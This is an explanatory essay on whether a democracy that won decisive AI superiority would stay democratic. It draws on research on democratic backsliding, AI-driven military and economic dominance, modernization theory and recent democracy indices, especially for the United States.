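# Would a democracy that gained decisive AI superiority stay democratic?

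## What is the worry about a democracy that wins the AI race?

Several countries, led by the United States and China, are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). People in democratic countries often hope a democracy will win, because they think an elected government, which answers to its citizens, is safer with great power. Fewer people have asked what winning would do to the democracy. The worry is that its government could stop being democratic and that nobody, at home or abroad, would be able to prevent it. Today, foreign rivals give a democracy's leaders a reason to keep the country united, soldiers and officials can refuse unlawful orders, and the state depends on its citizens' work and taxes. A government with a large enough lead in AI might have no rival to fear, and might need far fewer soldiers, officials and taxpayers.

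This worry assumes that AI systems do what their operators tell them and that the winner is a democracy when it wins. It therefore differs from the fear that AI systems will escape human control and the fear that a dictatorship will win the race.

### How democracies weaken and end

Democratic backsliding is the weakening of elections, liberties or checks on power by a government that came to office legally. In Senegal between 2006 and 2008, for instance, President Abdoulaye Wade restricted the right to protest, tampered with the electoral calendar and created an upper house of parliament with a majority of his own appointees. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) uses the term more broadly and also counts military coups.

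Bermeo calls the most common method of weakening a democracy "executive aggrandizement", in which an elected leader removes, step by step, the checks that courts, the legislature and agencies place on the office. In Turkey, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan won a referendum in 2010 that let the president name 14 of the 17 judges of the Constitutional Court. After another law in 2014, more than 3,000 sitting judges lost their posts within six months. Each change went through a vote or a lawful decree, so the leader could present it as the will of the people.

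A self-coup is quicker and breaks the law. A sitting leader tries to take over the powers of other branches or to stay in office illegally, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992 when he shut down Congress. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, counted 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022. In 2016, Bermeo thought they were dying out in democracies, citing Niger as the only case from 2000 to 2013. But John Chin and Joe Wright, writing in Asia Times in December 2024, reported that a third of all attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1946 had come in the preceding decade.

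Democratic breakdown is the point at which a country stops being a democracy, whether by coup or by gradual backsliding. Venezuela passed that point after electing Hugo Chávez, but Ecuador did not, even though its president, Rafael Correa, also weakened the legislature and the press. Cleary and Öztürk's *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown?* defines breakdown as the point where the damage becomes part of the system, through an undemocratic constitution, the end of term limits, or a civil service that puts the leader's orders above the constitution.

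### What decisive AI superiority would be

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 for a lead in technology and other means that would let its holder achieve complete world domination. Decisive AI superiority is a state's version of this advantage, a lead in AI so large that no other state or coalition could resist it by military or economic means. A democracy could have such a lead without conquering anyone, and there would still be the question of whether it would stay democratic.

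The two main routes to it are force and wealth. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) expect AI to change the balance of power in three areas, two of which match these routes.

Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to the military route, since they deter even a much stronger country from attacking. A country that struck first would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's silos, mobile launchers and missile submarines at once, and stop whatever the rival still managed to fire. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that cost, not physics, has prevented this. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the country buying interceptors goes bankrupt first. But at two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examined, research and administration made up between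 50% and 70% of spending, and most of that pays for mental work that AI could do. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the rival would go bankrupt first.

Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading country could then afford radar satellites that spot the wakes of submarines, underwater drones that follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. A state able to disarm all others without unacceptable damage to itself would have Bostrom's decisive advantage, as Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*

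AI would also help the side that is hiding its nuclear weapons. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes drones that mimic the signature of a missile submarine and fake images that an adversary slips into a satellite feed, and concludes that a decisive lead may be short and hard to verify. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani say a country would be unlikely to gamble on dominance even if its first strike were 95% effective. Against an arsenal of 1,000 warheads, such a strike would leave 50. Even a country with a large AI lead would therefore need a nearly perfect first strike to gain dominance this way, and would have to be sure of it beforehand.

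**The economic route.** A country might instead outgrow all the others without attacking anyone. Tom Davidson makes this argument, tentatively, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Economies have lately grown at a roughly constant rate, doubling about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same constant rate, the ratio between them never changes. AI and robots that could do all human work would alter this, because a country could turn its output into more labour, which would produce more output, and so on. Growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. In Davidson's simplest version, each country's output follows the equation

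Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is its output at the start, t is time and k is a constant common to all countries. The growth rate at any moment is then kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast, and the ratio between the largest country and any other rises without limit.

Suppose the leader's economy is 50% larger than the follower's when both are growing at 3% a year. The follower is then about 14 years behind. If both follow the same accelerating path, they stay 14 years apart. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years amounts to seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large as the follower's.

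Trade complicates this, because countries that trade with one another grow like a single larger economy. The United States produces only about a quarter of world output, so if it went alone, other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country has to pass half of world output before accelerating growth works in its favour. He cites Britain as evidence that a country could, since its share of world output grew about eightfold during the industrial revolution. A footnote to the Forethought essay applies an eightfold rise to the United States today. The ratio of American output to the rest of the world's would go from 1 to 3 to 8 to 3, giving the United States a little over 70% of the total. The same rise would give China two thirds.

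Britain is a doubtful precedent, however. Its share of world output started very small and never came near half. The post *Britain Was Too Small* quotes an estimate that British incomes per person, which rose by 45% between the 1760s and the 1850s, would have risen by only 5% without easy access to foreign markets. Much of the gain also went to Western Europe as a whole. Britain's lead did not last, either. According to Works in Progress' *The decline and fall of Britain*, American industry was 50% more productive per worker than British industry by 1870 and twice as productive by 1914.

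Davidson considers this kind of catching up the most serious objection. Copying is easier than inventing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying American training techniques. American AI companies would also earn a great deal by selling abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. German firms, for example, would use American AI to build new kinds of robots in Germany, and the German government could tax them. To prevent this, the US government would have to block an enormous number of profitable sales by American companies. Davidson can imagine two groups doing this: a bloc of the United States and its allies that wanted to shut out authoritarian states, or a small group that had already seized the American government in a coup and ran it with obedient AI. Because competing companies in a free country leak technology, a government that had already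 thrown off its domestic checks would find the economic route to superiority easier than a democratic government would, so democracy might be lost before the country gained superiority.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the forecast *AI 2027*, replied in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* that copying would be too slow to matter. If the leader's technology advances at 100 times the normal pace while foreign engineers still need months to take a product apart, the copy is obsolete by the time it appears. Davidson answered that the foreign engineers would have AI too, but granted that a leader could pull away if it gained more than half of the world's useful physical capital within about six months of its burst of AI progress. The disagreement is largely about how fast robots and factories could multiply, and there is little evidence on that.

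### When early leads last

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, turned this dispute into a model. A leader and a follower differ in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in how much hardware they have. Some forces shrink these gaps, such as the spread of knowledge, and others widen them, such as the leader's ability to invest its extra income in more hardware. With plentiful hardware, and with a technological lead that would fade if left to itself, the gap widens when

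βρ > λₓλ_z.

On the left, β is how much using AI improves the technology, and ρ is how much improvements in the technology increase its use. On the right, λₓ and λ_z are the rates at which leads in quality and in use fade. So an early lead can grow even though knowledge leaks, if learning from use outpaces the leaking.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations, each covering 20 years. In about a fifth of them, the two sides returned to parity. In 39% to 62%, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, the leader ended at least 100 times richer than the other side. Of these runs, 96% involved an "intelligence explosion", in which a lead in AI speeds up its own growth. In the remaining runs, the gap widened slowly, and the leader was on average about 30% richer after 20 years.

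These shares depend on the range of values Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities, and Sytsma does not offer them as forecasts. Sytsma drew the rate at which a technological lead fades or reinforces itself evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and every positive value means an intelligence explosion. Five eighths of the runs therefore contained one by assumption, and none of those could converge. More than half of the other runs did. The more useful result is that an early lead tends to last if AI research comes to accelerate itself in one country and the gains do not spread, and otherwise usually fades or stays modest. The model also leaves out alliances, and Sytsma states that economic dominance does not by itself give a country the power to coerce others.

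### The argument in four steps

Suppose that a democracy does reach decisive AI superiority. The case for doubting that it would stay democratic runs as follows:

1. Foreign rivals, the possibility of refusal by soldiers and officials, and dependence on taxpayers each restrain a democratic government.
2. Decisive AI superiority weakens all three restraints.
3. Written institutions, such as constitutions, courts and election laws, may not hold without them.
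4. No outside power could then correct the result.

History is the main evidence on whether the restraints in step 1 are real. Rome after the destruction of Carthage and nineteenth-century Britain show what happened in two states after they surpassed their most dangerous rivals. Failed self-coups show what refusing to cooperate can achieve, and states that live on oil revenue show how governments behave when they need little from their citizens. Having rivals may weaken restraints as well as strengthen them, because a foreign enemy gives a government its best excuse for emergency powers.

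Step 2 has no precedent, so the evidence for it is analysis of what AI can replace. By definition, a country with decisive AI superiority has no rival that can check it. Refusal and taxation weaken as checks only if the government also replaces soldiers, officials and workers at home with AI, and it could hold the lead without doing so. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* gives the strongest version of the step. It argues that if the head of a government programme used the first superintelligent AI to seize power, the AI could defeat any army the president sent, and Congress would have even less recourse. A commenter objected that overwhelming military superiority did not give the United States control of Vietnam, Afghanistan or Iraq, and that people inside an organisation defect, leak and sabotage when its chief grabs power. These are good objections to the scenario of a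 sudden seizure by one official, but they have less force against the scenario of an elected government that holds the lead lawfully and replaces its staff over several years.

The evidence for step 3 is statistical and comparative. It covers how often rich, old democracies break down, how far the leading AI democracies have eroded since 2016, and whether emergency powers shrink again. Cleary and Öztürk compared five countries and found that the opposition's conduct significantly affected whether democracy survived. Attempts to force a leader out before the next election contributed to breakdown in Turkey, Venezuela and Thailand, while patience helped democracy to survive in Ecuador. All five were weak democracies, so the finding may not carry over to a strong one. But leaders also try to seize power in stronger democracies. Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea* describes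 the country as a consolidated democracy, meaning one with very little apparent risk of breaking down. On 3 December 2024 its president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law at about 10:30 in the evening. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* recounts that the National Assembly voted against it shortly after one in the morning, and that Yoon gave way at about 4:30. The law supported the Assembly, but stopping Yoon also required enough people to act on that law within a few hours.

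Step 4 depends on whether outsiders have ever reversed such a loss, and on whether a lead would last long enough to stop them. Outsiders have done so at least once, in 1994, when an international intervention returned Haiti's elected president to office three years after a military coup. It worked because the intervening powers were far stronger than the men who held Haiti, but a state with decisive AI superiority would be far stronger than those trying to intervene. Sytsma also simulated what a follower could do once the leader was five times richer. The harshest package of restrictions on the leader's technology and hardware kept the gap from reaching 100-fold in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of the cases with one. Davidson suggests in the Forethought essay that a country could make even a temporary lead permanent by claiming the resources of the solar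 system while it was ahead. Those resources are vast, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Claiming them could produce lock-in, a political arrangement that those living under it can no longer undo.

This step is weaker if an alliance wins. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, and if they held the lead jointly, each government would still have to contend with the others.

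## Do rich, long-established democracies break down?

The United States, the most likely democratic winner of the AI race, is very rich and has held elections for more than two centuries. Political scientists have long thought that such countries hardly ever stop being democracies, which is the simplest reason to expect the winner to stay democratic. Wealth and age are separate arguments, however, and the evidence that wealth protects democracy is somewhat better than the evidence that age does.

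### What "consolidated" means

In the best-known account, Linz and Stepan's *Toward Consolidated Democracies* (1996), a democracy is consolidated when it has become "the only game in town". No significant group seriously tries to overthrow the system. Even in a severe crisis, an overwhelming majority believes that change must come through democratic procedures. Everyone in politics is used to settling conflicts by the established rules, and expects that breaking them would harm whoever broke them and would probably fail.

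This account fits coups and rebellions better than it fits executive aggrandizement, because an elected leader who weakens the courts through votes and decrees can claim to be working within democratic rules.

In *Another Institutionalization* (1996), the Argentine political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell argued that calling a democracy consolidated means predicting that it will probably last, without any theory of how it became so durable. He doubted that the concept added anything. He also argued that scholars were measuring new democracies against an idealised picture of old ones. They treated Italy, Japan and India as consolidated, apparently because these democracies had lasted, despite wide gaps between their formal rules and how politicians behaved. O'Donnell observed that Venezuela still held elections, but that its congress, parties and courts no longer worked even roughly as their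 rules prescribed. Venezuelans elected Hugo Chávez less than three years after the paper appeared.

### The income threshold

In *Modernization*, Przeworski and Limongi (1997) classified 135 countries as democracies or dictatorships for each year from about 1950 to 1990, leaving out six that drew at least half of their income from oil. They then grouped the years by income per person, in 1985 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries, and counted how often democracies broke down at each level.

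| Income per person | Years under democracy | Breakdowns | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to $1,000 | 72 | 9 | 12.5% |
| $1,001–2,000 | 245 | 14 | 5.7% |
| $2,001–3,000 | 184 | 7 | 3.8% |
| $3,001–4,000 | 150 | 5 | 3.3% |
| $4,001–5,000 | 107 | 2 | 1.9% |
| $5,001–6,000 | 113 | 1 | 0.9% |
| $6,001–7,000 | 121 | 1 | 0.8% |
| above $7,000 | 619 | 0 | 0% |

The richest country to lose its democracy was Argentina, which had an income of $6,055 per person in 1975, the year before a military coup. Above that level, 32 democracies lasted a combined 736 years without a breakdown, including 252 years of economic crisis. Przeworski and Limongi concluded that a democracy above that income could be expected to last forever.

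That goes further than the data allow. If the true risk were 1 in 500 a year, there would still be almost a one-in-four chance of seeing 736 country-years without a breakdown. All of those years also fell within the Cold War, so we can't tell from them how rich democracies behave when they have no dangerous rival.

Researchers also disagree about whether income is what protects rich democracies. Aleman and Yang call a high level of development "by far the best guarantor of democratic resiliency". But according to *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis*, the link between income and democratic survival disappears after allowing for lasting differences between countries, such as their histories. Boix and Stokes (2003) disputed a separate claim, by Przeworski and Limongi, that growth does little to bring down dictatorships.

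Income can help predict whether Norway will be a democracy in ten years even if it is only a sign of something else that keeps democracies stable. But if older historical causes produced both a country's wealth and its stable democracy, becoming several times richer through AI would add no protection.

### Is an old democracy safe or lucky?

In *Which Democracies Will Last?*, Milan Svolik tries to distinguish democracies that have become safe, or "consolidated", from those that have merely survived so far. Svolik estimates that a new democracy has about a 1 in 33 chance of breaking down each year. At that rate, more than half of new democracies would last twenty years without becoming any safer, so one country's survival is weak evidence that it has consolidated. Svolik therefore treats consolidation as something that can't be observed directly, and infers it from a large, lasting drop in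 democracies' risk of breakdown.

*The hunt for stable democracy* (Svolik 2014) counts 90 breakdowns of democracy between 1789 and 2008. Soldiers or security forces caused 55 of them, and elected leaders who undermined democracy from office caused 27. The rest happened in civil wars or popular uprisings. After about two decades of democracy, the risk of a coup drops sharply, and the yearly risk of breakdown falls from 1 in 33 to about 1 in 200. Svolik found no such drop in the risk of a takeover by the elected leader. A takeover of this kind is the more relevant danger here, since a government with decisive AI superiority would already be in office.

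*Is democracy in danger?*, by the political scientist Daniel Treisman (2021), reached a more comforting result. It used several databases to estimate how a democracy's yearly risk of breakdown depends on its income, age, growth and other characteristics. In two of the three databases used to separate coups from takeovers by insiders, older democracies had a lower risk of insider takeover too. Such takeovers are few, and the two sets of estimates come from different models, so it is hard to say which is right.

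### The dispute over rich democracies today

Treisman's estimates also support the income finding. In one widely used database, a democracy with twice the income of an otherwise similar one was about a third less likely to break down in a given year. Treisman found no significant change in risk after 1989 in his main models. This is some evidence against the idea that the Cold War was preventing democracies from breaking down, although the models cover poor countries as well as rich ones. For a country with the income and political history of the United States, he estimated an extremely low risk of breakdown, far below that of any democracy that had failed.

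Brownlee and Miao's *Why Democracies Survive* (2022) takes the same side. It objects that commentators after 2016 fitted Brexit, Donald Trump's election and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's rule into one story of democratic decline. In an angry reply, *The Danger is Real* (2022), Yascha Mounk accused Brownlee and Miao of trying to revive a long-dead consensus.

Those who worry about rich democracies mostly argue that these countries are weakening from within. Roberto Foa and Mounk pointed in 2017 to falling support for liberal democracy, especially among the young. Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt argued in 2018 that American politicians had stopped treating their opponents as legitimate and stopped showing restraint in using their legal powers.

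Treisman tested both claims. To test the one about public support, he used a dataset by Christopher Claassen, who combined 52 survey questions asked between 1988 and 2017. Claassen had found that when support for democracy falls, a country's democracy score tends to fall afterwards. Treisman split the sample and found that this held for weaker democracies, but that the effect in liberal democracies was almost exactly zero. In Poland, Hungary, Spain and the United States, support tended to rise as democracy scores fell.

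This is a good argument against Foa and Mounk's explanation, but it is not very reassuring. If democracy can weaken in Hungary while Hungarians' support for it grows, public support is not much of a safeguard.

There is much less evidence on politicians' norms. The most systematic study Treisman found covered 20 Latin American countries, and its result depended on Argentina and Uruguay, where the armed forces themselves favoured dictatorship. Levitsky and Ziblatt's claim about civilian politicians remains largely untested.

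Treisman's forecast has two weaknesses for this question. He warns that it holds only if past mechanisms persist, and decisive AI superiority would change several of them. It also covers only complete breakdown. When he looked at countries that merely lost the status of liberal democracy, the protective effect of income was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because there were few cases.

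Treisman's account of global democracy has also become dated. In a later version, *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023), he still put the share of countries that are democracies close to its peak. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that rates countries with the help of thousands of experts, put that share at 56% in 2010 and 52% in 2020. Its annual review, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), counted 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, which puts the share at 49%. These ratings are judgments, and the experts' standards may have shifted. Treisman notes that V-Dem's separate measure of political polarization put the United States in 2020 above Germany in 1932.

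### Hungary, Poland, Turkey and Venezuela

Hungary is the clearest exception to the income finding. In 1987 its income on Przeworski and Limongi's scale was $5,650, 7% below the threshold, and by 2018 its economy had grown by much more than that. Hungary was a liberal democracy in 2010, when Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to replace the constitution. The news site DesPardes reports that Orbán also filled the judiciary with allies, changed the electoral rules in his party's favour and cracked down on independent media.

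Nord and colleagues date the end of Hungarian democracy to 2018, when it was 28 years old. Hungary's score on the Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with civil liberties and checks on the executive, has dropped by 0.45 since 2009. Svolik found that coups become rare after a democracy's first two decades, but that the danger from elected governments does not fade with age. In Hungary, the elected government did the damage without a coup.

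V-Dem's figures stop at the end of 2025, before Hungary's parliamentary election of April 2026, for which an opposition had organised against Fidesz. The result is evidence about whether Hungary can recover, but a fairly rich democracy had already broken down.

Poland moved toward democratic breakdown, then reversed course. The Law and Justice party won a majority in 2015, packed the Constitutional Tribunal with its own judges and took control of public broadcasting. Unlike Fidesz, it never had the two-thirds majority needed to rewrite the constitution. It lost its majority in the October 2023 election, and a coalition under Donald Tusk took office.

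Repairs have been slow, partly because allies of Law and Justice kept the presidency and could veto new laws. V-Dem lists Poland as becoming more democratic, but at the end of 2025 it still rated the country an electoral democracy, one grade below a liberal democracy. Both countries had grown much richer since the end of communism, so wealth does not explain why democracy broke down in one and not the other. The size of the governing party's majority may explain much of the difference.

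Turkey is a weaker test of the theory because it was poorer than Hungary and its army had overthrown elected governments before. In some of Treisman's models, earlier breakdowns made another one several times as likely.

Venezuela's income per person was $6,939 in 1957, above the threshold, and the country had been a democracy for about forty years when Chávez was elected. But much of its wealth came from oil, and oil wealth may protect democracy less than other kinds of wealth.

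The claim that no democracy falls above a certain income is therefore no longer true, but no democracy as rich and as old as the United States has yet broken down. Only a few dozen countries are even roughly comparable, and none of them has held decisive superiority over the rest of the world.

### How often countries recover

Hungary and Poland also show that backsliding can end in different ways. To measure how often it ends in breakdown, Nord and colleagues look for small yearly declines in a country's electoral score that add up to more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the end of 2025, 44 countries were in such a decline. Of the 28 that were democracies when it began, 15 (54%) had already stopped being democracies.

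This does not mean that a democracy in decline has a 54% chance of breaking down. V-Dem identified eight of the 13 survivors only in the past two years, and some of them may still fall. But the count also leaves out South Korea and Mauritius, because they halted their declines, and it includes Burkina Faso and Niger, where soldiers seized power. The figure is even less informative about rich countries. Greece, for example, stopped being a liberal democracy soon after its decline began in 2020, but it is still a democracy, and its decline seems to have paused.

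V-Dem calls a recovery a "U-turn" if the country starts to become more democratic within five years of the end of a decline. Ten countries were making U-turns at the end of 2025. Five had avoided breakdown, and three had broken down but quickly restored democracy.

Some of these recoveries may not last. A new government inherits the powers its predecessor accumulated, and often finds them useful. Zambia's voters replaced the increasingly authoritarian Edgar Lungu with Hakainde Hichilema in 2021, but Hichilema's government has begun to go back on its commitment to strengthen democracy, and V-Dem's ratings for the country are falling again. Recent democratic gains are generally fragile. Of 14 countries that were democracies at some point before or during the reversal of such gains, only four were still democracies in 2025.

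The temptation would be greater for the successor to a government with decisive AI superiority. If that government had used AI to free itself from domestic checks, its successor would inherit the same systems and would have to give up far more power than Hichilema to restore the checks.

### Why wealth might protect democracy

AI could make a country much richer while reducing the human work needed to produce its wealth. Whether the income finding would still apply depends on why wealth has protected democracies so far. There are four main explanations.

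Przeworski and Limongi suggest that people in rich countries have **less to gain from seizing power**. In their argument, rival groups can either accept a share of the national income or fight for all of it. If extra money matters less to people the more they already have, winning the rest is worth less in a rich country. A fight also destroys factories and other capital, and rich countries take longer to make up the loss.

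The first part of this argument works only if satisfaction levels off faster than the logarithm of income, which is a stronger assumption than Przeworski and Limongi state. If satisfaction grows with the logarithm of income, doubling a person's income brings the same gain whether they are rich or poor.

This explanation could still hold after automation, because it doesn't depend on people's work producing the wealth. But it holds only if taking power requires a destructive fight, and Orbán took control of Hungary through elections and legislation while the country's factories kept running.

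The argument from **a broad middle class** depends much more on work. In a developed economy, employers need the cooperation of skilled employees, who know things that their superiors do not. Rulers cannot easily run such an economy by command, and its people have the income and organisation to resist them. Przeworski and Limongi describe this as a common explanation for the fall of dictatorships, but doubt that it accounts for many cases. If AI did most of the work, people might still have middle-class incomes from shares or government payments, but they would lose the power they get from being needed as workers.

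A large middle class is also supposed to make politics less bitter by reducing inequality. Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, describe how people who see the economy as unfair can become cynical about the whole political system. Treisman found no link between high inequality and democratic breakdown, so the evidence for this argument is mixed.

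A third possibility is that modern **wealth is hard to seize**. A government can take over an oil well and keep most of its value, but it cannot confiscate an engineer's skill, and companies and investors can move abroad. This explanation partly assumes that wealth depends on workers' skills. Data centres and automated factories would be easier to seize, since they stay where they are and do not need a large, willing workforce. In one of Treisman's databases, high oil and gas income was associated with a greater risk of breakdown, which fits the idea that the kind of wealth matters.

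Finally, rich countries have **educated citizens**, who may value democracy more and be better at noticing and resisting a power grab. Przeworski and Limongi found that democracies whose workers had more years of schooling were more likely to survive, but income still had a much stronger effect after they accounted for schooling. Education could help people defend a democracy even if it had no economic use, so this protection could outlast the need for human work. But governments would have less reason to pay for schooling if the economy no longer needed educated workers.

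## How much have the leading AI democracies eroded since 2016?

The United States leads the world's democracies in AI. The United Kingdom, South Korea, France, Canada, Israel, Japan and India also have notable AI industries but are far behind. Three organisations publish yearly scores for democracy or freedom in all eight countries. All three score the United States lower than they did in 2016, by between 4% and 31%.

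### How the three indices work

V-Dem's experts rate specific features of a country's politics, such as how much the government censors the media and how impartially officials apply the rules. Usually at least five experts rate each feature independently. V-Dem then combines dozens of these ratings into the Liberal Democracy Index and publishes an uncertainty range for each score.

Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), an annual survey by an American advocacy group, scores countries on 25 questions worth up to 4 points each. Political rights account for 40 of the 100 points and civil liberties for 60. The survey rates the freedoms people have in practice rather than the performance of governments as such. A legislature that stops scrutinising the president therefore probably lowers a country's score less here than on V-Dem's index, where checks on the executive are a main component.

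The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), the research arm of *The Economist*'s parent company, scores countries' democracy from 0 to 10 based on elections, the working of government, civil liberties, political participation and political culture. Participation and culture depend largely on citizens, so those two scores can stay high while a government weakens the checks on itself.

### Which countries have declined

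Five of the eight countries belong to the G7 group of large industrial democracies. Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy* gives their scores on the Liberal Democracy Index:

| Country | 2016 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.83 | 0.57 | −0.26 |
| United Kingdom | 0.79 | 0.69 | −0.10 |
| Canada | 0.76 | 0.74 | −0.02 |
| France | 0.81 | 0.80 | −0.01 |
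| Japan | 0.74 | 0.73 | −0.01 |

The United States had the highest score of the five countries in 2016 and the lowest in 2025. Most of the British decline came after 2023, and Nord and colleagues added the United Kingdom to their list of countries becoming more autocratic only in their latest review. Canada, France and Japan have hardly changed.

India has declined so far that Nord and colleagues now count it as an autocracy. Freedom House, which is less severe, has cut India's score from 76 to 62 since 2005 and moved the country from "Free" to "Partly Free" in 2020. In an earlier V-Dem review, Israel fell out of the liberal democracy category in 2023, for the first time in over 50 years. South Korea's rating improved significantly in 2025, after the country removed the president who had declared martial law.

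The leading AI democracies have not all followed the same trend since 2016. But among the five countries in the table, democracy has eroded most in the one with by far the best chance of decisive AI superiority.

### The United States in 2025

The indices agree that American democracy weakened in 2025, but not on how much:

| Index | Scale | 2016 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem Liberal Democracy Index | 0–1 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
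| Freedom House | 0–100 | 89 | 84 | 81 |
| EIU Democracy Index | 0–10 | 7.98 | 7.85 | 7.65 |

In one year, the score fell by 18% of the full scale on V-Dem's index, 3% on Freedom House's and 2% on the EIU's.

Only 36 of V-Dem's 25,464 yearly country scores, which go back to 1789, show a larger one-year drop than the American one. The largest was in the Netherlands in 1940, the year Germany invaded. V-Dem gives a 68% chance that the true American score for 2025 lies between 0.51 and 0.62. Even the top of that range is well below 0.73, the lowest American score between 2005 and 2024, so chance disagreement among the experts is unlikely to explain the fall, although a shared bias could explain part of it.

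The worst losses were in checks on the president. V-Dem's measure of legislative constraints fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest point in over 100 years. The experts thought Congress had become much less likely to investigate illegal or unethical conduct by the executive, and that other oversight bodies had also weakened. They also saw more government effort to censor the media and less academic and cultural freedom. Nord and colleagues put freedom of expression at its lowest level in 60 years.

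American elections seemed to hold up in 2025, partly because V-Dem's experts assess the conduct of elections only in election years. The 2025 figures therefore still describe the November 2024 vote. But V-Dem's separate Electoral Democracy Index fell from 0.84 to 0.74, because it also covers free speech and the media.

Nord and colleagues at V-Dem write that the speed with which American democracy is being dismantled is "unprecedented in modern history". V-Dem's steering committee is more cautious in a statement on the same data. It calls the drop considerable, stresses the uncertainty and places the United States in the range of its scores from the 1960s and 70s. But similar scores can reflect very different problems. In the early 1960s, southern states kept most of their Black citizens from voting, while the present score is low mainly because of a powerful presidency.

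Freedom House gives similar reasons for its much smaller cut, citing a paralysed Congress and a president who acts alone, pressure on free expression, and weaker safeguards against corruption. Its score for the United States had already fallen from 94 in 2010 to 89 in 2016, before Donald Trump first took office, while V-Dem's stayed almost level until 2017. The EIU also moved the United States from "full" to "flawed" democracy in 2016.

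Such verdicts can easily go too far, as that of a fourth index, the Polity Project, did in 2020. Pew Research Center reports that Polity cut the United States from +10, its top score, to +5 that year, a score at which it no longer classed the country as a democracy. Trump lost the presidential election that November, and despite his attempt to overturn the result, Joe Biden took office in January.

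### Ratings by political scientists

Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) is more useful for following changes within a year. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, has asked hundreds of colleagues several times a year since 2017 to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. The average rating was 67 in November 2024, just after Trump's re-election. It fell to 55 in February 2025 and to 53 in April, the lowest on record, then recovered slowly to 60 by July 2026.

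A rating of 60 is close to what experts recently gave Mexico (60) and Poland (63), and far below the United Kingdom (83) and Canada (88). It is about the same as the lowest rating of Trump's first term. When the July survey asked 568 experts to describe the current system, 55% chose free and fair elections with only moderate checks on those in power. Another 41% chose unfair elections with weak checks. Only 3% thought the checks were strong.

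Bright Line Watch surveyed 492 political scientists again between 3 and 17 October 2026, shortly before the congressional elections. It reported that ratings had stabilised and partly rebounded after falling in early 2025, but that the prospect of Republican losses had increased fears of federal interference in the vote.

The timing of the fall and recovery in Bright Line Watch's ratings is a reason to be cautious about V-Dem's figure, which describes the situation on 31 December 2025. By then, the ratings had started to recover but were still well below their level before Trump returned to office.

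### Are the experts biased?

Before the fall of 2025, the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng questioned expert scores like these. They looked at indicators that do not depend on judgment, such as how often governing parties lose elections, and found little sign that democracy had declined worldwide over the previous decade, even though expert scores had fallen. They suggested that the experts might have become more pessimistic while democracy stayed about the same.

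Partisanship is another possible source of bias. American political scientists lean heavily towards the Democratic Party, and they may rate their country more harshly when a Republican is president. Averaging five experts' ratings does not remove a bias they share, because averaging cancels only independent errors.

Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues (2024) replied to Little and Meng in *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*. They searched 19 rounds of Bright Line Watch surveys for the kind of expert bias Little and Meng had described and did not find it. But some of them help run the surveys they were defending. Their article also appeared a year before Trump's second term began, so it can't settle whether experts overreacted to events in 2025.

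More recent results count against the idea that expert ratings simply reflect partisanship. Bright Line Watch's ratings rose by seven points between April 2025 and July 2026 under the same Republican president, and V-Dem's American score fell from 0.79 to 0.75 under Biden in 2024. Bright Line Watch's experts also expected to rate American democracy in 2032 at 72 if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028, 67 if a Republican without Trump's endorsement wins, and 49 if a Republican with it wins. Most of their worry is therefore about Trump's part of the Republican Party rather than Republicans in general.

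Despite these results, the experts may still be wrong about the size of the decline. Bright Line Watch adjusts its experts' forecasts because they have been too pessimistic in the past. Its surveys of the public also show that people's ratings of a given year can change considerably without any new facts about that year. Democratic voters rated American democracy at 56 in 2017, but in July 2026 they rated its condition in 2017 at 63. That seven-point difference is as large as the entire recovery in the experts' ratings since April 2025.

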